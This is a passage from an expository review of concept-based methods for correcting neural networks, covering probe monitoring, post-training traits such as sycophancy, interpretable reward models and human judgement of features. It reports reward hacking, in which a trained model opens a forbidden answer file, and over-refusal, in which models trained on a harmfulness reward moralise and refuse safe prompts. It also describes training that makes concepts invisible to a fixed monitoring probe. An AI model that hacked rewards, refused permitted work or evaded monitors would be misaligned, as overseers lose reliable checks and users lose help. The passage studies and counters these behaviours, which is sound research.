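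Penalising reliance on a concept sometimes removes the concept from the activations as well. Training can reduce the gradient-times-input penalty by making the readout less sensitive to **v**, or by making the activations vary less along **v**. On Waterbirds, it made the final activations vary less. The average activations for water and land merged, and even a newly fitted nonlinear probe could no longer find the background. Several of the most accurate penalties had this result. Developers can prevent this by stopping the penalty from adjusting the **z** · **v** factor, so that it can change only the readout. This might be useful if the network has other tasks that need the background.

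Finally, the concept can survive in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Suppose the activations for water pictures are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for land pictures are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so the LEACE condition holds and no straight line separates the two groups. But the product of the two numbers is +1 for water and −1 for land, and a later layer can learn to approximate that product.

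Fel and colleagues observed this with their erasure methods, but not with their penalties, when they trained the whole Waterbirds network and erased the background at the intermediate layer. They could also produce it in a small artificial network by changing how often they updated the blocked direction. With updates every 20 steps or more, the concept came back in a form that a linear probe could read. With updates every 10 steps or fewer, linear probes found almost nothing, but the network was clearly still using the concept, because its accuracy just after a new removal was 80%, against 65% for the best possible model without the concept. This was a single run of a toy network, but it suggests that updating the direction very often can make the concept harder to detect without stopping the network from using it.

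### Why a corrected model needs a new probe

A developer may want to keep checking for the concept after the correction, for example to see whether later training has brought it back. If they reuse the probe or direction from the correction, a low score could mean that the concept has gone, moved or changed form. Fel and colleagues distinguish these cases using five levels of monitoring, each of which lets more of the original monitor change. The table shows the results for each level on Waterbirds after LEACE at the intermediate layer.

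| Level | Monitor | AUROC for the background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original direction | 0.44 |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | 0.59 |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | Above 0.98 |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | Linear detection recovered within two layers |
| 5 | A separate model that examines the input or output | – |

Someone who stopped at the first or second level would conclude that the background was gone. A result at the fifth level would show only that the background is visible in the picture, not whether the corrected model still represents it.

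At the fourth level, a simple linear detector could read the background two layers later, which suggests that the network itself had turned the hidden information back into a usable form. This also answers a common doubt about the third level. A probe's success there may reflect the probe more than the model, because a powerful enough probe can work out a concept for itself, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) cautions.

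When training has only moved a concept, a new linear probe can still detect it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives an example from language models that learned to avoid harmful content. When the probe used in training stayed fixed, the model's activations shifted across the probe's boundary, and the probe stopped working. When the researchers kept updating the probe, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees. A new linear probe fitted to one of the trained models still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in a harmless answer about a dessert.

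The correction may have worked even if a new probe finds the concept, because activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). To check whether the model relies on the concept again, the developer still needs the single-change test from the opening section.

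## Keeping unwanted traits out of a language model during post-training

Fel and colleagues also used concept directions to correct language models, which can learn unwanted traits along with the skills developers mean to teach. A language model first learns to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a calculation is right, or from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer.

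Developers also limit how far the model moves from its starting point. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, build on a standard result about the best possible outcome of such training:

*π*(*y*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

Here *π*₀(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* before training, *π*(*y*) is its probability afterwards, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and *β* sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original probabilities. Suppose the reward gives 1 point for accuracy and 0.5 for agreeing with the user, because the people who compared answers slightly favoured agreement. Two answers are equally accurate and equally likely before training, but only one agrees with the user. After training, that answer is 1.6 times as likely as the other if *β* = 1, and 148 times as likely if *β* = 0.1. The reward is a single number, so half a point for agreement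 has the same effect as half a point for anything else, and a slight preference can become a strong trait.

### A reward model with readable weights

One remedy is to make the parts of the reward visible. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) cut off a Llama 3 language model at its middle layer and attached a sparse autoencoder there. The resulting model, SARM, scores an answer as a weighted sum of feature activations, *r* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ. They trained the autoencoder on the last word or punctuation mark of each sentence to get features for what a sentence is about rather than for single words. They learned the weights from ordinary preference pairs by minimising −log *σ*(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected), where *σ* turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. For example, a gap of 2 means an 88% chance that people prefer the chosen answer.

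GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then described each feature based on the texts that activate it. One feature, for harmful actions and advice, has a weight of −0.000877. If an answer activates it at 100, it lowers the reward by about 0.09, and doubling the weight would increase that reduction to about 0.18. Doubling the weight wouldn't change the scores of answers that don't activate the feature, just as Wang and colleagues' edit to the pneumonia model didn't change the scores of patients without asthma.

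Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most closely linked to safety by a constant. Scores then rose for the chosen answers to safety-related prompts. Scores for all other answers, including the rejected answers to the same prompts, hardly changed. So the edit was selective, but they do not report whether the edited model ranked more pairs correctly.

Using readable features did not make the SARM reward model less accurate. Its largest version scored 73.6 on a standard test of reward models, while a conventional reward model built on a Llama model about twice the size scored 71.8. SARM's score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the autoencoder.

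The feature names are less reliable than the reward arithmetic. GPT-4o linked one positively weighted feature to communication, privacy and ethics, but the first of the feature's three sample texts is a stock closing line that invites further questions. Someone who raised the feature's weight to reward ethical answers might also reward the closing line. The layers below the autoencoder also keep changing while the reward model trains, so a feature could come to carry information its name doesn't describe, as leaky concept scores do in a bottleneck model.

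### Using features to correct the preference data

A person can also change the pairs from which a reward model learns. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, started from about 102,000 safety-related pairs and a reward model trained on them:

1. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the reward model's activations.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity differed between chosen and rejected answers.
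3. GPT-4o rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and they kept the 32 with a rating of 5.
4. They scored each pair by how much more the chosen answer activated the safe features, and how much less the unsafe ones, than the rejected answer did.
5. They altered the pairs at one end of this ranking and trained a new reward model.

In one pair, someone asks for a named man's credit card details. The chosen answer refuses and the rejected answer pretends to supply them, and the pair scores 5.88. In another, someone asks how to use a stranger's personal information without getting caught. The chosen answer explains how to cover one's tracks and the rejected answer advises against it, and the pair scores −2.28. The second pair looks mislabelled, and removing such pairs should help.

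To test the ranking, Shi and colleagues also swapped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, which should reduce safety. The table gives results for the larger of their two reward models, which has 3 billion parameters.

| Change to the preference data | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Labels swapped in 5% of pairs, at random | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Labels swapped in 5%, picked by the gap in reward | 81.1 | 54.5 |
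| Labels swapped in 5%, picked by safety features | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| 4% of pairs removed, at random | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| 4% removed, picked by safety features | 96.5 | 90.9 |

Swapping 5% of the labels cut the safety score by almost 20 points and left the chat score intact, so the 32 features do find the pairs that matter for safety. Removing pairs to improve safety is weaker evidence, because it raised the score by only 1.6 points and the gain depended on the settings. With 16 features instead of 32, removing 4% of pairs gave the smaller reward model a safety score of 92.97, the same score as removing 4% at random.

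The ranking also fails to separate mislabelled pairs from useful ones that score low. In one useful pair, a user wants to make an animated picture from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use, and the chosen answer helps while the rejected one refuses. Training on this pair discourages needless refusals, but it scores −3.94, lower than the mislabelled pair, so the method would discard it first. A person who read the pairs before deleting them could keep it.

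Neither study reports training a language model on the corrected reward, so we don't yet know whether the correction would change an assistant's answers. The first formula is a reason for caution, because it implies that even a small leftover reward for an unwanted trait can have a large effect.

### Explaining a trait away

Other corrections change how the language model itself is trained. Bhalla and colleagues group several of them under the idea of explaining away. If something other than the model's weights already accounts for the trait in the training answers, fitting those answers doesn't require building the trait into the weights.

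Suppose the chosen answers have a cheerfulness level of 5 and the model's own answers have a level of 2. Ordinary training changes the weights until the model reaches 5. If a program instead adds 3 units of cheerfulness to the model's activations throughout training, the model already matches the chosen answers on cheerfulness, so training changes only other things. When the program stops adding them, cheerfulness returns to 2. If the program had added 4 units, training would have overcorrected by lowering the model's own level to 1.

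To reduce a trait, ordinary steering subtracts the trait's direction while the model runs. Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead adds the direction while the model trains. They used persona vectors, which are concept directions for character traits, found by subtracting one average activation from another.

A prompt can keep out an unwanted trait too. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts ask for the trait, for example with an instruction to be cheerful, and users' later prompts omit that instruction. Developers can also subtract a score for the trait from the reward, or filter out the examples or words that show it.

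To test ways of keeping unwanted traits out of a model, Bhalla and colleagues planted five in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict and a habit of mentioning goblins. They did this by altering the training data for 5% of prompts in both fine-tuning and preference training. In the goblin experiment, about half of the answers to one set of test prompts mentioned goblins. Steering, prompting and reward corrections all substantially reduced the planted traits. Filtering out words was less reliable for broad traits such as overconfidence, which don't depend on particular words. The researchers knew which traits they had planted, which made the test easier.

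### Faults in a real preference dataset

Bhalla and colleagues looked for unplanned traits in Dolci, the public preference data for the OLMo 3 language models. They grouped related autoencoder features and measured how much more often each group appeared in chosen answers than in rejected ones. These differences predicted how the model's answers would change after training, with an *R*² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect prediction). The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the predictions may be less accurate for other prompts.

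The search found preference pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests. On standard tests, models did refuse fewer harmful requests after preference training than before. A person could therefore have found this fault in the data before training.

Adjusting the reward was the most effective correction. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this raised refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently, without a matching rise in refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit.

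Bhalla and colleagues first steered the model away from refusal on the chosen answers, expecting training to compensate by strengthening refusal. This failed because training instead weakened the effect of the refusal direction itself. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers worked better. The steering then accounted for the refusals in those answers, so training was less likely to reduce refusals in general.

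Side effects appeared when traits tended to occur together. In another experiment, the researchers tried to reduce a single formatting habit, such as bold type, and counted the others by searching the text. Most methods also reduced emoji, tables and dashes. Autoencoder features were more selective than other directions but removed less of the target habit, perhaps because each feature covered only some uses of bold type.

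The methods also worked poorly on narrow faults. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four, including flattering replies to speculative physics questions and invented web links in replies on sensitive subjects. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. To prevent a third fault, questionable fan fiction, they removed matching examples from the preference data, but the model still learned to write more of it. They then found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the fine-tuning data, which they had not filtered.

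### Sycophancy that nobody could find in the data

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, was harder still. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured it in OLMo 3 7B after each stage of post-training and found that the rate more than doubled during preference training. Fel and colleagues studied the same rise with a test in which the model answers a factual multiple-choice question and the user then objects, for example by saying the answer is wrong and telling the model to admit the mistake. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model changes its answer. As they describe it, this includes changes that correct a real mistake, so a model that never corrected its mistakes would also score well.

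Sycophancy was hard to foresee from the preference pairs. A language model that judged the answers found it in less than 1% of the data, and more often in rejected answers than in chosen ones. Someone reading the pairs might therefore conclude that the data discouraged sycophancy.

The likely cause is how the developers made most of the pairs. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen answers, and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected ones. Training on such pairs teaches a model whatever distinguishes the large model from the small one. The large model gives better answers, but it is also more than ten times as sycophantic, and the trained model apparently picks up that trait even when no single answer displays it. An experiment in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* supports this account. Training only on the pairs written by the large and small models produced more sycophancy than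 training on the full dataset, while training only on the remaining pairs, which GPT had judged, produced less than half the effect.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) takes a different view, at least in its title. Across 1,553 of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the chosen answers lay further along a sycophancy direction than the rejected ones by an average of only 0.020, and the median difference was zero. By its count, OLMo 3 7B also processed about 17 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference pairs, partly because training went through the fine-tuning data twice. The tiny difference per pair does not rule out the preference stage as a cause, since the rate doubled there, but it does confirm that checking pairs one at a time would find very little.

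Fel and colleagues used a sycophancy direction to select 30,000 of the about 260,000 pairs in OLMo 3's full set for removal, but filtering them out reduced sycophancy only slightly. The words that most strongly activated this direction looked much like those that most strongly activated a random one.

Correcting the reward didn't help much either, because the correction can leave the gap between two answers unchanged. Suppose the chosen answer earns 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, and both have a sycophancy score of 0.3. Subtracting that score from each reward leaves 1.7 and 0.7. The gap is still 1.0, so preference training proceeds as before.

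The reliance penalty does not need a visible difference between the answers. Preference training raises a margin, which is how much more likely the chosen answer has become relative to the rejected one. Fel and colleagues penalised the dependence of that margin on the sycophancy direction, using the gradient-times-input form from the previous section. The data stayed the same, but training had to raise the margin in other ways.

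The baseline for judging each method was training with a lower learning rate, which reduces both the sycophancy and the skills a model acquires. Filtering, reward correction and inoculation prompting did about as well as this baseline. Preventative steering did better, and the gradient-times-input penalty did best. The penalty kept sycophancy close to its level before preference training while preserving the gains on six benchmarks. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, and suitable penalty strengths for all three models lay between 0.1 and 1.

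Other forms of the penalty, including shuffling, failed here although they had worked on Waterbirds. Fel and colleagues suspect that those forms need some sign of the trait in the data. The successful penalty only prevented sycophancy from increasing, so whatever the model had learned in fine-tuning remained. The test was also narrow, since it used only one kind of objection to factual answers. A model might pass it and still praise a bad business plan.

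This case shows a limit of human oversight through reviewing training data. Careful reviewers could have approved every pair, and the model could still have become more sycophantic. Testing the model before and after each stage did reveal the change, and testing the two models that wrote the answers could have given a warning before training began. But both the tests and the penalty require someone to think of sycophancy first.

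### Penalising the thought of a forbidden file

In reinforcement learning, a model can also earn reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Fel and colleagues built a number puzzle in which Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target, while the target itself was in a file that the model was told not to open. A correct solution earned a reward of 1.0 on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second and 0.84 on the fifth, so the model could earn more by opening the file and solving the puzzle in fewer attempts.

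This correction targets expression rather than reliance. A direction in the activations detects prohibited actions, and the program records its highest value during each attempt. The program compares that value with those from 31 other attempts at the same puzzle and subtracts up to 0.4 points from the reward for each standard deviation above the average. For example, two attempts that succeed immediately would each earn 1.0 before this adjustment. If the one that opened the file is 1.5 standard deviations above average, its reward falls to 0.4. If the honest one is 0.5 below average, its reward rises to 1.2.

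Fel and colleagues then gave the trained models chess puzzles in which the best move was on a different forbidden file. The models had not been trained on these puzzles.

| Training on number puzzles | Opened the file, numbers | Solved honestly, numbers | Opened the file, chess | Solved honestly, chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 15% | – | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
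| Score from the model's own activations | Almost never | 96–98% | 0.4% at most | 48–60% |
| Score from a separate, frozen model | Almost never | 96–98% | 0.4% at most | 71% |

With ordinary training, the model learned to open the file within about ten updates. When the attempts that opened the file were discarded before each update, the model still learned to open it in two of three runs. A random direction had no effect, so the choice of direction matters.

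"Honestly" means only that the model didn't open the file. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model could have learned that pattern, which is another shortcut. The chess results are better evidence because that pattern doesn't help in chess. They also show that the correction works on a second task, which few of the experiments in earlier sections tested. Still, both tasks involve a file containing the answer, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a different kind of cheating. A simple rule could also have subtracted points whenever the model opened a named file. Fel and colleagues do not report a comparison with such a rule, and an internal score would be most useful where no such rule exists.

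How training uses the score affects later monitoring. In one version, training could also lower the score by changing the activations directly, and the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, although a newly fitted probe still worked. In the other versions, the original probe's accuracy after training was between 87% and 90%.

### When the internal score is the whole reward

For harmful answers, Fel and colleagues trained two chat models on harmful prompts with no task reward, using only a reward based on a harmfulness direction and a penalty for drifting from the original model. The models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and a Llama model whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The table gives results for Mistral. An automatic judge rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the last column covers safe prompts that the researchers did not use to choose the final version of each model.

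| Training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | New safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 91% |
| Preference training with an outside judge | 0.25 | 92% | 91% |
| Earlier method that trains through a probe | 0.16 | 98% | 91% |
| Reward from a frozen copy of the model | 0.01 | 80% | 67% |

The frozen copy almost eliminated harmful answers, and the result held on other harmful prompts. Fel and colleagues report "a few more refusals", but the share of new safe prompts left unanswered rose from 9% to 33%. The researchers had accepted only versions that answered at least 80% of the first set of safe prompts, and the chosen version just met that limit. For Llama, the unanswered share of the new safe prompts rose less, from 11% to 19%. Each setting had a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

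With longer training, the answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals. These contained nothing harmful, so their harmfulness scores stayed low, and a developer who watched only that score would have missed the decline in quality.

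## How well people find faults and judge features

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers had planted the fault or already suspected it. A developer with a new model has to notice the fault first. Accuracy scores help little, because validation and test data often contain the same shortcut as the training data (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). The developer then has to identify the feature behind the fault, give usable feedback and decide whether the feature is unacceptable. People can make mistakes at each of these steps.

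### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people notice a fault. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added an artificial signal (a hospital's text tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) to the pictures of one class.

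To check that a network relied on the signal, the researchers added it to pictures the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network faulty if it reassigned more than 85% of those pictures to the class linked to the signal. They called a network normal if it reassigned fewer than 10%, whichever signal they added.

They then examined three kinds of explanation: heat maps, concept scores based on the method of Kim and colleagues, and lists of the training pictures that most influenced an answer. They scored heat maps on a measure of visual similarity, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the faulty network's input gradients scored 0.65 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For the blurred background, the score was only 0.21. So a heat map can reveal a tag if someone looks at a tagged picture, but it is unlikely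 to reveal a blur.

A highlighted tag doesn't prove that the network uses it, either. On tagged pictures, a normal network's gradients had a similarity of 0.56 to the same ideal map, not much below the faulty network's 0.65. On pictures without the tag, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar (0.37). But a developer normally has only one of the networks, so can't compare them, and maps of untagged pictures can't highlight the tag.

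Concept scores gave fewer false alarms. The faulty network's scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not differ significantly from the normal network's. But concept scores cover only the concepts that someone chooses to test. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a program that cuts pictures into segments and treats each segment as a possible concept. The program isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

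In the user study, 200 people judged dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and gave the other group no warning. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
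|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who did not know about the shortcut. That may be slightly too strong, since heat maps and concept scores each lowered the faulty model's rating by a point even without a warning. But a one-point difference means little by itself, because people who had a warning but no explanations rated the faulty model a point higher than the normal one. A middling rating of 3 would also probably not stop anyone from deploying a model.

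*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic about the same problem, with a subtitle that says some explanations "may be effective". It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation when the user doesn't know the shortcut. Such a score can show that an explanation contains a sign of the fault, but not that a person would notice the sign.

Poor explanations can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes three experiments in which a total of 1,150 crowd workers studied a classifier's behaviour and then tried to predict its answers. One experiment used a classifier trained on biased pictures of wolves and huskies. People given uninformative explanations predicted a classifier's answers less well than people given none.

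A program can detect some faults. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers by testing one candidate cue at a time. It finds training examples that contain the cue but don't have the label associated with it, then checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often for these examples than for examples without the cue.

The 1,000 invented photographs from the opening section, which include 25 landbirds over water, show how such a test would work. A classifier that uses only the background would label all 25 as waterbirds, and none of the 500 birds over land. A classifier that uses only the bird would mislabel about one of the 25. If every bird appeared over its usual background, there would be no landbirds over water to count, so the test could not detect that a classifier was using the background. A person looking at the photographs might still notice that every waterbird is over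 water.

### Whether the order of examples biases feedback

People's feedback may depend on which explanations they see first. In a 2021 study, Nourani and colleagues found that people who first saw a system succeed relied on it too much, while people who first saw it fail underestimated it. But those participants chose what to inspect and could not correct the system.

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, used a task closer to explanatory interactive learning. Participants saw blurred photographs of people, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found the face, though there was no classifier. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face.

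In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs in one session, and 60% of the boxes were correct. The wrong boxes came mostly in the first half for one group, mostly in the second half for another, and evenly throughout for a third. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 photographs each. The share of correct boxes in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group. The researchers then told everyone that feedback had updated the model, and showed all three groups the same second session.

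| Measure | More errors early | Errors evenly spread | Fewer errors early |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session: share of the face inside the person's final box | 76% | 75% | 76% |
| One session: overlap with the model's wrong boxes on difficult photographs | 19% | 24% | 24% |
| Second of two sessions: share of the face inside the person's final box | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Second of two sessions: overlap with all the model's boxes | 63% | 62% | 61% |

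The clearest order effect is in the second row. People who saw many errors early were less likely to leave a wrong box in place when the photograph was difficult. Pesenti and colleagues report no standardised effect sizes, but the raw difference is only five percentage points, and the groups did not differ in how much they said they trusted the model. Between sessions, order had no significant effect on agreement with the model. In both experiments, it did affect how much worse people's feedback was on wrong boxes than on correct ones, but the differences were small and inconsistent. A developer who is still worried about order within a session can shuffle the examples.

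The difficulty of the photographs mattered much more than their order. In the first experiment, people's final boxes covered 88% of the face on easy photographs and 62% on difficult ones. Even when the model's box was exactly right, the final box covered only 67% of the face on difficult photographs, so people often moved boxes they should have left alone. In a real correction loop, mistakes like these would teach the model to ignore genuine evidence. The blur and the time limit probably made such mistakes more common than they would be in careful work.

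A face also has a definite position, and nobody had to decide whether the model should use the face. These experiments therefore test whether people can correct which part of an image a model uses, but not whether order affects harder judgements about what it should use.

### Whether people agree on what a feature means

There is no equally clear answer for a concept inside a language model. Madsen and colleagues studied how well people agree about the concepts in Steerling-8B's library. A language model had named the concepts, so the researchers had to rule out, in particular, the possibility that it had given a plausible name to a group of texts with nothing meaningful in common.

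For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words most strongly associated with the passages carrying that label. A word's score is

lift = *P*(word | concept) / *P*(word)

If "insulin" appears in 2% of the passages with the label but in 0.1% of all passages, its lift is 20. Nine annotators saw only the word lists, and usually three judged each concept. Each annotator wrote a name for the concept and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept.

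Annotators recognised a concept (a rating of 4 or 5) in 55% of responses, gave a borderline rating in 27%, and called the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. Agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43. Differences between concepts therefore explained about 43% of the variation in ratings, and the rest came from different ratings of the same concept. All the annotators agreed on whether the words formed a concept for 53% of the concepts, compared with about 26% expected if three people had answered at random with the same overall odds.

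In a second phase, eight annotators rated how well names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing who or what had written each name. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names that people had written in the first phase averaged 3.50. This is good evidence that the library's names are not generally meaningless. The comparison with human writers is not entirely fair, because the language model had named each group from 50 to 100 sample tags, while the people had only a word list. Some concepts also need specialist knowledge that an annotator may lack.

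As a check in the same phase, Madsen and colleagues included wrong names taken from other concepts with similar wording. Ratings of these names averaged 2.72, with a standard deviation of 1.30, so a fair number of annotators probably gave a wrong name 4 or 5. A person who only approves names would accept some wrong ones.

The word lists came from labelled text, not from Steerling-8B's activations. The study therefore tests whether the names suit the texts, but not whether the model's concepts respond to the same thing, and a person editing the model needs both to be true. The model's developer ran the study, which covers only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library.

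### The work of turning a judgement into a correction

Practitioners who can see a fault may still not know how to remove it. In *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) interviewed five people who build image classifiers at work and had about five years' experience on average. All five had used heat maps to find cases where a model attended to the wrong thing. They valued the maps but found the trial-and-error search exhausting. They also found it very hard to use what they had learned to steer the model's future behaviour.

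Sun and colleagues then built DeepFuse, a program that reduces the work in four steps:

1. It collects pictures in which the model's attention overlaps with background objects, so that a person can sort out the unreasonable cases.
2. For each of these, it suggests a better area of attention, which the person can confirm or redraw.
3. It retrains the model to reduce both its errors and its attention outside the confirmed areas.
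4. It shows how attention and accuracy changed.

Twelve experienced engineers used DeepFuse over two days to correct a classifier that labelled people in photographs as men or women. Every participant produced a model with better accuracy and better attention than existing techniques had produced. Over 80% expected the program to make them better at assessing a model's weaknesses and improving its performance. In a similar experiment by Satriani and colleagues, which simulated the user, the best attention came with a large loss of accuracy. DeepFuse's result may be partly due to the areas it suggests, which save the user from drawing every outline. But like the feedback in that experiment, DeepFuse's search for background objects would miss a model's reliance on a person's clothes.

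In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave users more direct control through a program that displays a neural network's reasoning as a decision tree. The tree matched the network's answers about 97% of the time. A user can rewrite the tree, and the program converts the new version back into a network. In the co-editing version, the program can also adjust the user's thresholds or reorganise the tree, within a limit the user sets on how far it may depart from the original.

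Chen and colleagues compared three groups, totaling 43 people from a university, aged 19 to 30. One group could only read the tree, another edited it alone, and the third edited it together with the program. The tasks were to predict income, house prices and heart disease. For each task, the researchers split the data into two parts with different patterns. They trained the original network on one part and gave participants a guideline rule learned from the other, so the person and the model disagreed.

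| Measure | Read only | Edited alone | Edited with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the data behind the original network | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the data behind the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Number of edits | – | 14 | 9 |
| Editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Editing with the program took about half as long as editing alone and gave better accuracy on both kinds of data. But the finished trees differed more from the guideline rule, needing an average of 6.6 changes to match it, compared with 3.1 after editing alone.

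The editors also understood their models better. On heart disease, people who had edited alone correctly predicted 89% of the model's answers without looking at the tree, compared with 61% for people who could only read it. This is partly because people can more easily predict a rule they wrote themselves. The readers also faced a model trained on data that conflicted with the guideline. So the result shows that people understand a model they have rewritten, but it is weaker evidence that editing helps them understand the original model.

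### Deciding what is unacceptable

In the first row of that table, people who edited alone made the model 19 percentage points less accurate. In the second row, they made it about 22 points more accurate, though the overall effect of the type of explanation was not statistically significant there. Whether the edits were harmful therefore depends on which data the model is meant to handle. Someone has to decide that, because it can't be determined by measuring the model.

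Whether people accept a feature can depend on the decision it is used for, even when the feature helps the model predict accurately. In Chen and colleagues' heart-disease task, the patient's age is one of four inputs, and few doctors would object, because the risk of heart disease rises with age. Age might also help a hiring model predict how long an applicant will stay in a job, but many people would still call it an unacceptable reason to reject someone, and many countries restrict its use by law.

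Experts can disagree within each field too. Suppose a hospital uses the heart-disease model to decide who gets a scarce treatment. One doctor might keep age because it helps predict who will benefit, and another might remove it because it gives older patients lower priority. In hiring, a recruiter might regard years of experience as the best evidence of skill, while an employment lawyer might see it as a stand-in for age. All four people could understand what the model is doing, so a better explanation would not settle either dispute.

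Disagreement was common in some small studies. The data scientists who tried GAM Changer disagreed about the same curve in a loan model, and the students who marked concepts for CBDebug agreed only about half the time when the concepts were words. Before their main study, Chen and colleagues asked 14 students to write their own rules. Most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning over more accurate ones. One followed a suggested rule because it made sense to her, and another rejected the suggested rules because they didn't make sense to that student. These students were working on unfamiliar tasks, so their responses don't show how often experts disagree.

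Chen and colleagues warn that an edited model can reinforce a user's mistaken beliefs. The user is also likely to find such a model convincing, because its reasoning matches their own. One of their participants said he could trust the model's prediction because it was "in line" with his own.

A developer who asks a single expert to judge features will therefore build that expert's values and mistakes into the model. Asking several people at least shows where they differ. Averaging their judgments would hide the disagreement, so someone responsible for the model's use needs to decide explicitly on contested features such as age.

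### People and language models as judges

Many of the corrections described earlier used a language model to judge features, mainly because of the cost of using people. Madsen and colleagues used one to rate 12.2 million concept-passage pairs, while human annotators checked 50 passages. Pesenti and colleagues paid each participant £1 to judge 40 photographs. At that rate, 12.2 million judgements would cost about £305,000. At six seconds each, they would take one person about ten years of full-time work. Reading a passage takes longer than finding a face, so the actual cost and time would be higher.

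Human review is practical for smaller jobs. *Sparks of Explainability* puts the cost of evaluating one explanation method with crowd workers at $50 per test scenario. The volunteers who pruned concepts from image models took about half a minute per task, and the researchers who used SHIFT read only 67 features.

A language model is also more consistent with itself than human annotators are with each other, as the intraclass correlation of 0.43 showed. Madsen and colleagues ran their judge without randomness in its word choice, so it should give nearly the same rating each time it is given the same prompt. But consistent ratings can still be wrong. The judge in the automated version of SHIFT, for example, agreed only moderately with people.

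People and Claude also miss different things. People in Adebayo and colleagues' study failed to reject faulty models when nobody had warned them, whereas Claude picked out most of the features related to chest drains in Fel and colleagues' X-ray experiment without a hint. This doesn't prove that Claude is better at finding faults, because it rated features one at a time and had to look for cues that were not evidence of the disease, while the human participants had to judge a whole model. A doctor at the hospital might also know things the images don't show, such as that staff had started using a different scanner for the sickest patients.

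A language model's errors can go unnoticed when the same model checks its work. Mistral Small named the concepts in Steerling-8B's library and also judged whether those concepts were present in the texts. If it got a concept wrong, it could make the same mistake both times, and the high score would look like confirmation. Madsen and colleagues recognised that a language model might accept fluent names it had written, so they brought in people who had not seen those names.

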